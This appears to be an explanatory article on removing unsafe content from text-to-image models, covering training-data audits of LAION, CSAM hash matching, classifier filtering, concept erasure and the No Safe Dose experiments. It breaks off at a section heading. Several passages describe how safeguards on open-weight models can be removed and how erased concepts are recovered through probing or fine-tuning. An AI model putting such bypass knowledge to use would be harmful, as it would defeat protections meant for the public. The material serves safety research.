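# Removing unsafe content from image-generating AI models: training-data filtering, model editing and whether the removal lasts

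## How image models learn from web data, and where content can be removed

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, FLUX or OpenAI's DALL-E, generates an image from a written description called a prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images, gathered mostly from the web, which contains pornography, gore, hate symbols and images of child abuse. A model trained on such a collection can generate the same kinds of images.

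Developers can remove unwanted content from the model itself in two ways. Data filtering removes image-caption pairs containing that content before training starts. Concept erasure edits a model after training so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. A concept is any kind of visual content that people can name and detect, such as nudity, a weapon or a painter's style. Both methods can look successful at first, but a harder problem is recovery, which is the return of a removed concept to the model's outputs by any route.

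### Where the training pairs come from

Many captions come from alt text, the short description a web page includes for readers who cannot see an image. The first Stable Diffusion models learned from more than 2.32 billion pairs of images and English captions (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Latent Diffusion*). The dataset's creators flagged images they considered inappropriate but left them in so that users could decide whether to remove them, and Stable Diffusion's developers kept them.

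Practice has changed since. *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's report on a model of that name, describes a training set of about 800 million images. GPT-4.1 wrote new captions for them, averaging 109 words, because alt text is often too short or wrong. Microsoft cleaned the set in nine steps. One step removes "not safe for work" (NSFW) images with a safety classifier, a model that labels images as safe or unsafe under some policy. The other eight are mainly for picture quality and deal with problems such as broken files, watermarks, blur and near-duplicates.

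### The parts of a model

Most current models have three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into an image. A denoiser turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by the text encoder's output. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed denoising the compressed grid to save computation, and noted that a developer can train the autoencoder once and reuse it in many models. In Stable Diffusion, the grid has an eighth of the image's height and width and four values per cell, according to *LGTM* (2026), so a 512-by-512-pixel image shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

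To train the denoiser, the developer compresses an image, mixes in a random amount of noise, and feeds in the noisy grid *z* together with the encoded caption *c*. The denoiser predicts the noise. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to shrink the squared error:

‖ true noise − predicted noise(*z*, *c*, *t*) ‖²

Here *t* indicates the noise level. (Newer models, including Lens, train on a related target called flow matching.) This objective doesn't distinguish wanted images from unwanted ones, so the denoiser gets better at whatever the pairs contain.

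The caption reaches the denoiser through layers called cross-attention, which link regions of the picture to words. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the other layers help to form a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore break the link between a word and a kind of picture while leaving the model with most of its ability to draw that picture.

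Developers rarely train all three parts. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser together, but Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made text encoder, CLIP, and keeps it frozen (its weights do not change during training). For Lens, Microsoft took the autoencoder of FLUX.2 and the language model GPT-OSS, froze both, and trained only the denoiser. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes reusing frozen parts as the standard approach, since training everything from scratch is expensive. Filtering the image-caption pairs therefore controls only what the denoiser learns. The text encoder still has associations from its own training data, which the image developer usually did not choose.

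These parts have changed over time. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) recounts how later developers replaced it with larger language models and swapped the denoiser's older U-Net design for a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. A few models now drop the three-part design. HiDream.ai's *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a single transformer that works on raw pixels and text together, with no separate autoencoder or text encoder. The paper still calls the modular design dominant. The smaller of the model's two versions starts from the weights of an existing vision-language model, so the image developer's filters again don't cover all of its training.

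### One generation, step by step

When a user types a prompt, many recent systems first use a language model to rewrite it into a longer, more detailed one. The text encoder converts the result into numbers, and the program fills a grid the size of the compressed image with random noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, by default 20 times in Lens. The autoencoder then expands the grid into a visible image. The whole run takes Lens about three seconds on one high-end graphics processor.

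At each step the program usually asks the denoiser for two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − unconditional prediction)

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced this technique. They got both predictions out of one network by blanking the condition at random during training, so that the network learned to work with and without it. (They write the weight as 1 + *w*, so their *w* is one less than the one here.)

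Suppose that, for one of the thousands of numbers in the grid, the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the prompted prediction is 0.30. With *w* = 0, the result is 0.20 and the prompt has no effect. With *w* = 1, the result is 0.30. With *w* = 7.5, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well past either prediction. A weight above 1 both follows the prompt and moves away from the unprompted image, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Schramowski and colleagues give the usual range as up to 20.

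The difference in the brackets, 0.10 in the example, is the model's estimate of what the prompt adds to the picture, and several safety methods change it directly. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, computes a third prediction from a list of unwanted themes and subtracts a term based on it. If that term were 0.08, the guided value would fall from 0.95 to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35. Gandikota and colleagues instead change the model's weights so that the prompted prediction for an erased concept moves to the other side of the unconditional one, from 0.30 to 0.10 in this example. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.20, guidance then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.55, so typing the concept's name pushes the image away from the concept.

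### What developers try to keep out

Lists of unwanted content are similar. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) uses nine categories: hate and harassment, violence and cruelty, sexual content, nudity, the planning of crimes, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. Schramowski and colleagues drew up a similar list from the policies of services such as DALL-E. Work on concept erasure adds artists' styles, copyrighted cartoon characters and celebrities' faces. These lists group together things of quite different standing.

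Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) comes closest to being illegal everywhere. Creţu and colleagues note that laws around the world already criminalise photographic AI-generated CSAM that reproduces the likeness of a real child, but countries differ on drawings and other fictional depictions. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train or test on CSAM, and Creţu and colleagues measured a harmless stand-in, so nearly all the evidence about the most serious content is indirect.

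Most of the nine categories are a matter of policy. An adult nude or a picture of a gun is lawful in many places, and a company forbids it because of its audience, its advertisers or its own view of harm. Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths of their method because, they observe, a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a developer who sets out to block only illegal content may succeed completely and still score badly on a nine-category test.

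Some content offends people in one culture but not in another. Even a respectful picture of the Prophet Muhammad deeply offends many Muslims, yet it fits none of the nine categories. A classifier with a single written policy can't account for these differences, and neither can a single list of concepts to erase.

### Four places to intervene

Developers can filter data before training a model by checking the images and sometimes their captions. HiDream.ai uses an NSFW classifier to remove images and also drops any sample whose machine-written caption contains a word on a list of sensitive terms. But a developer who finds a problem after training has to retrain the model to fix it by filtering. Gandikota and colleagues cite 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers retrained on data without explicit images. Training Lens, which Microsoft built to be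 cheap, took 192,000 hours.

Concept erasure takes far less compute because it edits the weights of a trained model. But an edit usually identifies its target by a word or short phrase, which creates a problem that filtering mostly avoids by examining the images themselves. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a word or phrase covers only a small part of the concept. People can describe Barack Obama without using his name, and erasing "man" damages "woman" because the two overlap in the model's internal representation.

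Steering during generation, as in Safe Latent Diffusion, changes the model's predictions at each step without changing its weights. It needs no retraining, and the operator can adjust its strength for each user. Methods of this kind often rely on what the model has already learned about the unwanted content, and more thorough filtering of the training data reduces that knowledge.

Screening uses programs outside the model. One checks the prompt before generation, and another checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion came with an image classifier that withholds pictures it labels NSFW.

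It is hard to choose between editing and steering on strength alone, and the main difference is who can undo them. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods of both kinds on Stable Diffusion 3, across seven kinds of harm. On its main score, where 100 is best, the unguarded model averages 41.2. Two weight edits, UCE and RECE, raise that slightly, to 48.6 and 51.0, and a steering method, SAFREE, raises it by a similar amount, to 47.9.

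A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. The developer runs every step, from checking the prompt to checking the image, so users can't skip any of them. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can remove the checks. The classifier that screens outputs is a separate program, and the steering term is an added calculation in the generation loop, so the denoiser works without either. Schramowski and colleagues saw this in 2022, when they tested a public website built on Stable Diffusion with examples they knew the bundled classifier would withhold. The site generated the images, apparently without restriction.

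The main argument for working on the data or the weights of an open-weight model is that the protection is part of the model people download. Gandikota and colleagues made a much stronger claim in 2023, that users could not easily get round their edit even with full access to the weights. A person who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Keeping the weights closed does not always prevent this, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, as Creţu and colleagues note.

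### Three meanings of "removed"

When a developer or a researcher reports that a concept is gone from a model, the report can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim of removal is that the concept no longer appears under ordinary prompts. To test this, researchers generate images from a fixed set of prompts and measure the unsafe-output rate, the share of images that a classifier or a person labels unsafe. This is a fair test of what ordinary users will see, but it does not show that the model has lost the ability to generate the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with random letters, from which an unedited model still produces a coherent picture. So if an edited model produces a coherent picture with no dog in it from the prompt "image of a dog", the picture alone is not enough to tell whether the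 edit destroyed the model's ability to generate dogs or only broke the link between the word and that ability.

In a stronger sense, a concept is removed if no input will produce it, or if finding such an input takes impractical effort. Researchers test this with probes, which are ways of searching for a removed concept without changing the model's weights. Nobody can try every input, so the result is always a matter of degree, and Creţu and colleagues propose measuring it in attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 in 100, a test of 50 images would find nothing about three times in five, and the researcher might well report the concept absent. Yet 299 attempts, each taking seconds, give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A low success rate is therefore little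 protection when a single image is enough to do harm.

In the strictest sense, a concept has been removed only if it is hard to relearn. Creţu and colleagues include this in the same measure, where the total time is the time to adapt the model plus the time per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. The developer of a closed-weight model wants the number of attempts to be very large, while the developer of an open-weight model needs the adaptation itself to be slow, ideally about as slow as training a new model from scratch. A model can do well on attempts and badly on adaptation. If its training data never included a concept, there may be no prompt that produces it, yet a short course of fine-tuning might teach it. It is useful to compare an edited model with one that never learned the concept. If the edited model picks it up much faster, the edit probably didn't remove all of it.

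Studies that seem to contradict each other often test different things. Gandikota and colleagues judged their edits mainly by the images that fixed sets of prompts produced. Lu and colleagues search for inputs and supply visual hints, but leave the weights unchanged. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) fine-tunes edited models and checks whether the erased concepts come back. Creţu and colleagues measure both the number of attempts and the effect of fine-tuning. The test used by Friedrich and colleagues is harder to classify. Nine in ten of its prompts are adversarial, which makes it much harsher than everyday use, but they are fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that the model can withstand someone who keeps trying.

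## What web datasets contain, and how well filters find it

Outsiders can inspect a training set only if somebody publishes it, and most of what they know comes from the LAION datasets. LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021, collected links to images, with their alt text, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. LAION-400M has about 414 million image-text pairs. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion, including the 2.32 billion English pairs used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that developers have become cautious about disclosing their data, so it is hard to tell how far newer models rely on LAION. Audits of LAION show what the web supplied up to 2022, and companies may train on something quite different today.

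### Three audits of LAION

In September 2021, users of a search page for LAION-400M began to complain that harmless queries returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched the page for ordinary words for nationalities and relatives, and got images from pornographic sites, some of them showing rape. Because a search engine can rank such images highly even when they are rare, they also took every image-caption pair whose caption contained a chosen word and checked whether the caption or link included any of seven mostly sexual terms. For "desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34.1 per cent of 34,516 pairs did, compared with 28.2 per cent for "Latina" and 16.4 per cent for "nun". LAION had estimated that less than 1 per cent of the images in the whole dataset were NSFW.

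These percentages are rough. One of the seven terms was "hot", which a simple text search also finds inside "photo" and "hotel", and the paper presents the check as a demonstration, not a serious filter. Even so, LAION's own labels performed badly. Of the 11,782 "desi" pairs that the check caught, LAION had labelled 164 as NSFW, 2,291 as unsure and 9,327 as unlikely to be NSFW. Even if half of the 11,782 were false alarms, the NSFW label caught at most 3 per cent of the rest.

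Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined captions instead of images. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and analysed them with pysentimiento, a program trained to detect misogyny and racism. It rated 0.298 per cent of the first sample and 0.344 per cent of the second as more likely than not to be hateful, targeted or aggressive. That is a relative rise of about 15 per cent, or 12 per cent between the nearest ends of the two confidence intervals. They conclude that larger datasets are more hateful. But LAION had also loosened its rule for how well a caption must fit its image, as they acknowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

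*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Thiel matched the dataset against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, looked for closely similar images, and ran classifiers. The researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million of the dataset's links.

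### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023. In its notice, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had applied its own filters for illegal content before release. Eight months later it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) describes how it compared fingerprints of the dataset's images and links with 16.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, without opening any of them. (The separate lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, which add up to 2,861, so some links presumably appeared on more than one list.)

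LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. The bound does not cover altered copies of known images, such as resized ones, because LAION used a type of fingerprint that matches only identical files. It also excludes abuse that the organisations have not yet seen and so could not include in their lists. Thiel's count of suspected images was already higher. LAION concluded that filters alone could not guarantee a clean dataset and urged other developers to obtain the same lists.

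The new dataset comes in two versions. For the first, LAION also removed pairs that had both a very high score from its NSFW classifier and a suspicious word in the caption, which made up 1.1 per cent of the original dataset. For the second, it removed every pair that scored above a much lower threshold, to take out most of the remaining NSFW images. This removed 176 million pairs, or 3.0 per cent.

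Withdrawing a dataset does not delete the copies people already have. LAION distributes a table of links and captions, and users download the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a privacy audit of the 12.8-billion-pair DataComp CommonPool, describes the same arrangement for that dataset. LAION therefore suggests that people with an old copy compare it with the new table and delete whatever is no longer listed. The new table omits tens of millions of links, nearly all of them harmless, so the comparison does not reveal which ones are illegal.

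### Newer audits

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors for content moderation. The dataset had been available for download since 2019. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that the centre knows or suspects to be abusive or harmful material of minors. The centre also reviewed 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used a detector built from them.

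The largest recent count comes from Amazon, which made about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that all of them came from scanning AI training data for matches with known abuse images, although newspapers and politicians took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Outsiders can't tell from the count how much CSAM the data contained. Amazon told reporters that it had deliberately set a loose threshold, "which yields a high percentage of false positives", and its reports included neither the files nor their fingerprints. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) adds that the company removed the material before training but did not say where it had come from.

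### Fingerprints of known images

The fingerprints in these searches are called hashes and come in two kinds. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is meant to change little when the picture looks much the same, so the program treats two images as a match if the distance between their perceptual hashes is below a threshold.

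In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a perceptual hash they used to remove duplicates from an open dataset of 103.8 million pairs. The program shrinks each image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, keeps 64 numbers that describe the coarse pattern of light and dark, and turns each number into one bit depending on whether it is above or below the median. Recompressing an image barely affects the result, but cropping can change it a great deal. Unrelated pictures with the same layout can also produce similar results. One false match grouped a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background.

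The usual tool for detecting child abuse images is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, whose exact design is secret. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, some of them near-identical copies. At the stricter of two thresholds it missed 24.1 per cent of those copies, with a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent. At the looser one it missed 17.8 per cent, and the false positive rate was thirty times higher. In 2008 Microsoft and NCMEC had set a target of recognising at least 99 per cent. The researchers asked organisations that hold real abuse material for a test on that material, but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper. Error rates on real material could well be lower, as they acknowledge, but would have to be far lower to meet the target.

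Hash matching also misses any image that has not already been identified and hashed. Its practical and legal advantage is that a developer can remove suspected CSAM without looking at it.

### Keywords, small classifiers and written policies

Finding unwanted content that nobody has catalogued requires a different method. The one that needs the least computation is searching captions for words on a list. This misses pictures whose captions don't mention what they show, which is common with alt text. Creţu and colleagues found that searching captions for "child" and "children" caught 10.6 per cent of pictures of children, while a list of 211 words, with common misspellings, caught 39.5 per cent. Longer lists also flag more harmless captions, particularly if the program matches parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration". Detailed machine-written captions, like those for Lens, should raise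 the detection rate.

The second method works on the image. CLIP's text encoder is paired with an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. LAION trained a small classifier to score these embeddings from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and reported that it was right on 96.1 per cent of 3,000 hand-labelled images. Accuracy is a poor guide to how many unsafe images get through, because if 3 per cent of a dataset is unsafe, a program that labels everything safe is 97 per cent accurate.

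An image classifier also does not process the caption. Birhane and colleagues applied LAION's recommended cut-off to their English sample in 2023 and found that 0.24 per cent of the pairs that passed had captions that were probably hateful. The share before filtering was about 0.34 per cent, so roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions remained. Some described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive photographs. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on text and images together.

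Developers can combine several image classifiers and drop whatever any of them flags. Aubin and colleagues did this with three classifiers, after first restricting their LAION images to those in the stricter Re-LAION release. This restriction removed 1.29 million images from a pool of 121.1 million, and the classifiers removed another 1.19 million. The team then checked by hand the 100 nearest neighbours of some known NSFW images in the remaining pool and found no more NSFW images. The classifiers also removed a good deal of harmless art. The images rejected just above one classifier's cut-off were mostly mild or entirely safe, and the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings.

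The newest filters are vision-language models, which take an image and a text together. One of them, LlavaGuard, is designed for safety labelling. It receives an image with a written policy and returns a verdict and a category, so an operator can change the rules by rewriting the policy, or in principle write a different one for each country. Friedrich and colleagues used it with a standard nine-category policy to label 7.94 million training images, and it marked 96,000, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe. When they counted every image flagged by LlavaGuard or any of three other classifiers, the figure rose to 14.7 per cent. The images were AI-generated, so neither figure is a rate for the web. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second gives a rate twelve times higher, and without human labels nobody can tell how much of the difference is unsafe content that LlavaGuard missed and how much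 is false alarms by the other classifiers. A contamination rate, the share of training images that a classifier labels unsafe, therefore means little unless the author names the classifier and the policy.

### A benchmark on pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding children in image-caption data, and their main test is valuable because it uses human labels. They chose children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit", and because a model can combine children and adult sexual content that appeared only separately in its training data. They counted any human under 18 as a child, whether in a photograph, drawing or sculpture, even if only part of the body was visible.

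The first test set was a labelled sample of pictures of people from CC3M, a heavily cleaned collection of captioned web images. It had 1,675 images with a child and 8,262 without. The second, which the researchers labelled themselves, came from a collection of faces called LAION-Face and had 237 images with a child and 1,748 without. The table gives some of the results. DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that reads only the caption, LLaVA is a general vision-language model, and Rekognition is Amazon's commercial service for analysing faces.

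| Sample | Method | Children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | "child" or "children" in caption | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| CC3M | 211-word list on caption | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| CC3M | DeepSeek-V3 on caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | LLaVA on image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | LLaVA on image and caption, plus 556-word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | DeepSeek-V3 on caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
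| LAION-Face | Rekognition on image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Rekognition plus DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions help even a good image detector, but on CC3M, raising the detection rate from 87.9 to 93.9 per cent more than tripled the false alarms. When the researchers ran that filter over all of CC3M, it removed 27.2 per cent of the images, although only about 7 per cent contained children, so roughly three-quarters of the images it removed had no child in them. The LAION-Face figures are less certain because they come from only 237 images of children, so the 92.4 per cent detection rate could easily be three points too high or too low.

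Creţu and colleagues mention concurrent work that used a vision-language model and reached 99.0 per cent on an easier test of detecting children. That study did not count drawings as children, and it measured detection only on images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", where a filter is least likely to miss a child.

The best method is also slow and expensive to run. It took 0.17 seconds per image on CC3M and 7.5 seconds on LAION-Face. At those speeds, processing the English part of LAION-5B one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. Developers can run LLaVA on many processors at once, but they may not be able to speed up a commercial service that limits its customers' requests. The researchers estimated that the best method would cost $23,400 for LAION-Face and at least ten times that for the larger dataset. They used LLaVA and the word list instead,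 which took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, the 2.32 billion English pairs would need about 117,000 processor-hours, well over half of what Microsoft used to train Lens.

Even a detection rate above 90 per cent leaves a lot behind in a large collection. CC3M had 2,267,817 images. An estimated 41.9 per cent showed people, 16.9 per cent of those showed a child, and the filter missed 6.1 per cent of the children:

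2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800 images

LAION-Face had 34,325,695 images, 11.9 per cent of them with children, and the cheaper filter found only 87.3 per cent of those:

34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000 images

The better method, which was too expensive to use, would still have left about 310,000 pictures of children. Filtering also shrank both datasets, so the remaining pictures of children made up about 0.6 per cent of the filtered CC3M and 2 per cent of the filtered LAION-Face. If the English part of LAION-5B had the same proportions as CC3M and went through the better of the filters used on CC3M, it would still contain around ten million pictures of children.

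### Whose harmless images the filters remove

False alarms matter more if they fall mainly on certain people. The clearest evidence that this happens concerns text. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate. They warn that careless filtering can erase marginalised languages and identities. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has tested pysentimiento across varieties of English, so their own counts could be biased in the same way.

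The evidence for image datasets is less direct. A filter built on the seven terms in the 2021 audit would have removed a third of the pairs captioned "desi" but only a sixth of those captioned "nun". Some of the removed pairs would have been ordinary photographs, though the audit doesn't show how many. The child filter may also have removed many images of young women, since its word list includes "girl" and "young woman". Consistent with this, Creţu and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered data were worse at generating young women from the prompts "woman" and "mother".

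This evidence is indirect. A direct test would run a filter over images that people have judged harmless and compare the share it removes from each group. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides part of the data for such a test by labelling the people throughout that dataset. The PhotoDNA experiment can't be used for this comparison, because more than 70 per cent of its celebrity photographs show white people and it does not report error rates by race.

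### Whether the content affects the model

A model may have been trained on more or less unsafe content than an audit of a dataset suggests. Some links stop working before developers download the images. Developers also discard most of what they collect for reasons unrelated to safety. Aubin and colleagues began with 2.1 billion English image-text pairs from LAION and kept 46.3 million, mostly because the other images were too small or not attractive enough. An abusive image in LAION-5B may therefore never have been used to train a particular model, and a developer with a private dataset may have trained on unsafe images that no auditor has counted.

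Counting links to CSAM does not show how the material affected a model, even if the model was trained on it. Thiel's report makes a reasonable judgment about that effect in a passage quoted by 404 Media. It argues that CSAM in the training data does not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's outputs, because the model can already combine the concepts of sexual activity and children. It still considers some influence likely, and identifies repeated copies as the main concern because they reinforce the images of particular victims.

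Cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that when Re-LAION-5B came out, Thiel praised it and asked for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. Runway ML removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that same week. Thiel's request was based on what the models could produce, regardless of which training data gave them that ability. To test whether CSAM in the training data was the cause, researchers would have to train two models on datasets that differ only in whether they include it, which they cannot legally do.

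## Training the same model with more or less unsafe data

Researchers can legally run this kind of experiment with other content that many companies forbid, such as gore and adult nudity. Friedrich and colleagues did so in *No Safe Dose*. They trained versions of the same text-to-image model, each on a dataset with a different amount of unsafe content, then gave every version the same prompts. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the data, because different companies' models also differ in design, captions and much else.

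### The seven datasets

The model has a denoiser with 1.2 billion weights and a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma. The researchers trained it on the 7.94 million images generated with FLUX and Midjourney, of which LlavaGuard had flagged 96,000 as unsafe. The contamination rate, *p*, is the share of training images flagged as unsafe, here 1.2 per cent, and the unsafe-output rate, *q*, is the same share for the images a model generates.

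The researchers removed the 96,000 unsafe images to make a dataset with *p* = 0. To raise *p* above 1.2 per cent, they added copies of the unsafe images, in equal numbers from each of LlavaGuard's nine categories, so images from rare categories repeat many times. Only about 190 of the 96,000 images showed self-harm, and the most contaminated dataset contains about 81,000 copies of them. The researchers also made three smaller datasets. Two are random samples with the original *p*, and the third includes all 96,000 unsafe images in a dataset of one million.

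Each model generated 10,000 images: 1,000 from safe prompts and, for each of the nine categories, 1,000 from adversarial prompts. LlavaGuard then labelled the images.

| Images in dataset | Unsafe images | *p* | *q*, all prompts | *q*, safe prompts | *q*, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
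| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

In the four large datasets, *q* rises with *p* and then levels off. Raising contamination from 0 to 1.2 per cent adds 4 percentage points to *q*, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent adds less than 1. Three other classifiers (LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and the Stable Diffusion safety checker) gave different rates for the same images, from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent at *p* = 0. But all three gave the filtered model the lowest rate and put the models at 1.2 and 5 per cent in the same order. Tripling the denoiser to 3.6 billion weights barely changed the results, which were 16.3 per cent without the unsafe images and 19.7 per cent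 with them.

The researchers summarise the pattern with a curve (both rates in per cent):

*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

At *p* = 0 the second term is zero, so the curve gives 16.6. At *p* = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so the curve gives 16.6 + 5.3 = 21.9, a little above the measured 20.6. For very large *p* it approaches 27.2. The curve is a useful summary, but it has four adjustable constants and the datasets have only four different values of *p*, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Friedrich and colleagues also infer that uncurated web data is at the halfway point of the curve. This doesn't follow, because the 1.2 per cent comes from AI-generated images.

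Training involves chance, so they repeated it from five random starting points at *p* = 0 and at *p* = 1.2, and generated five sets of images from each model. The five unfiltered models were very consistent, with averages from 21.6 to 22.0 per cent. The filtered ones varied much more, from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. Every filtered model still averaged below every unfiltered one, so the effect of about 4 points looks real. (There is probably an error somewhere in the published table of these results. For both values of *p*, its first row is identical to its first column, which independent measurements would almost never produce.)

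### Proportion, count and exposure

If the size of a dataset stays about the same, raising the proportion of unsafe images also raises their number and how often the model sees them during training. Any of these three changes could explain why *q* rises.

The number of unsafe images is the easiest explanation to rule out. The 7.94-million-image dataset and one of the million-image datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but *p* is 1.2 per cent in the first and 9.6 per cent in the second. The models trained on them had *q* values of 20.6 and 26.2 per cent. When the researchers kept *p* at 1.2 per cent and cut the dataset to a million images, they removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images, but *q* hardly changed. At 100,000 images, only 1,200 of them unsafe, *q* was higher, at 23.5 per cent. The researchers attributed this to the small dataset's lack of variety, and a separate measure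 of the variety of the model's pictures was about twice as bad.

Exposure, the number of times a model is trained on an unsafe image, is harder to separate from proportion. Every model in the table was trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so its exposure was 25.6 million × *p*, whatever the size of the dataset. That is about 310,000 at 1.2 per cent and 2.5 million at 9.6 per cent. To separate the two, Friedrich and colleagues trained an extra model at *p* = 0.6 per cent for twice as long. Its exposure doubled in the second half of training, but *q* only rose from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. By then its exposure equalled that of the model at 1.2 per cent, for which *q* was 20.0 per cent on the same 4,000 prompts.

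This suggests that the proportion of unsafe data is what matters, though a gap of 1.2 points between two single runs could easily be chance. The better evidence is that *q* stayed between 18.0 and 18.9 per cent at every check from shortly after the halfway point, but this comes from only one model at one low value of *p*.

If the proportion of unsafe images matters rather than their number, a filter that removes a given share of them should help as much in a large dataset as in a small one. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues called filtering "scale-invariant" above about a million images. In the revised version, they say only that it was equally effective at one million and eight million. The narrower wording is right, because production datasets such as the one for Lens are a hundred times larger than the largest one they tested.

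Some kinds of unsafe image had much more effect than others. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in the original dataset but added only 0.8 points to *q*, while nudity made up 27.9 per cent and added 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm did not rise as contamination increased from 0 to 1.2 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a hateful picture can be an arrangement of ordinary things. That seems plausible for hate, but the experiment shows little about self-harm, because 190 images among nearly eight million may have been too few to have an effect.

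### Safe prompts and the "17-fold amplification"

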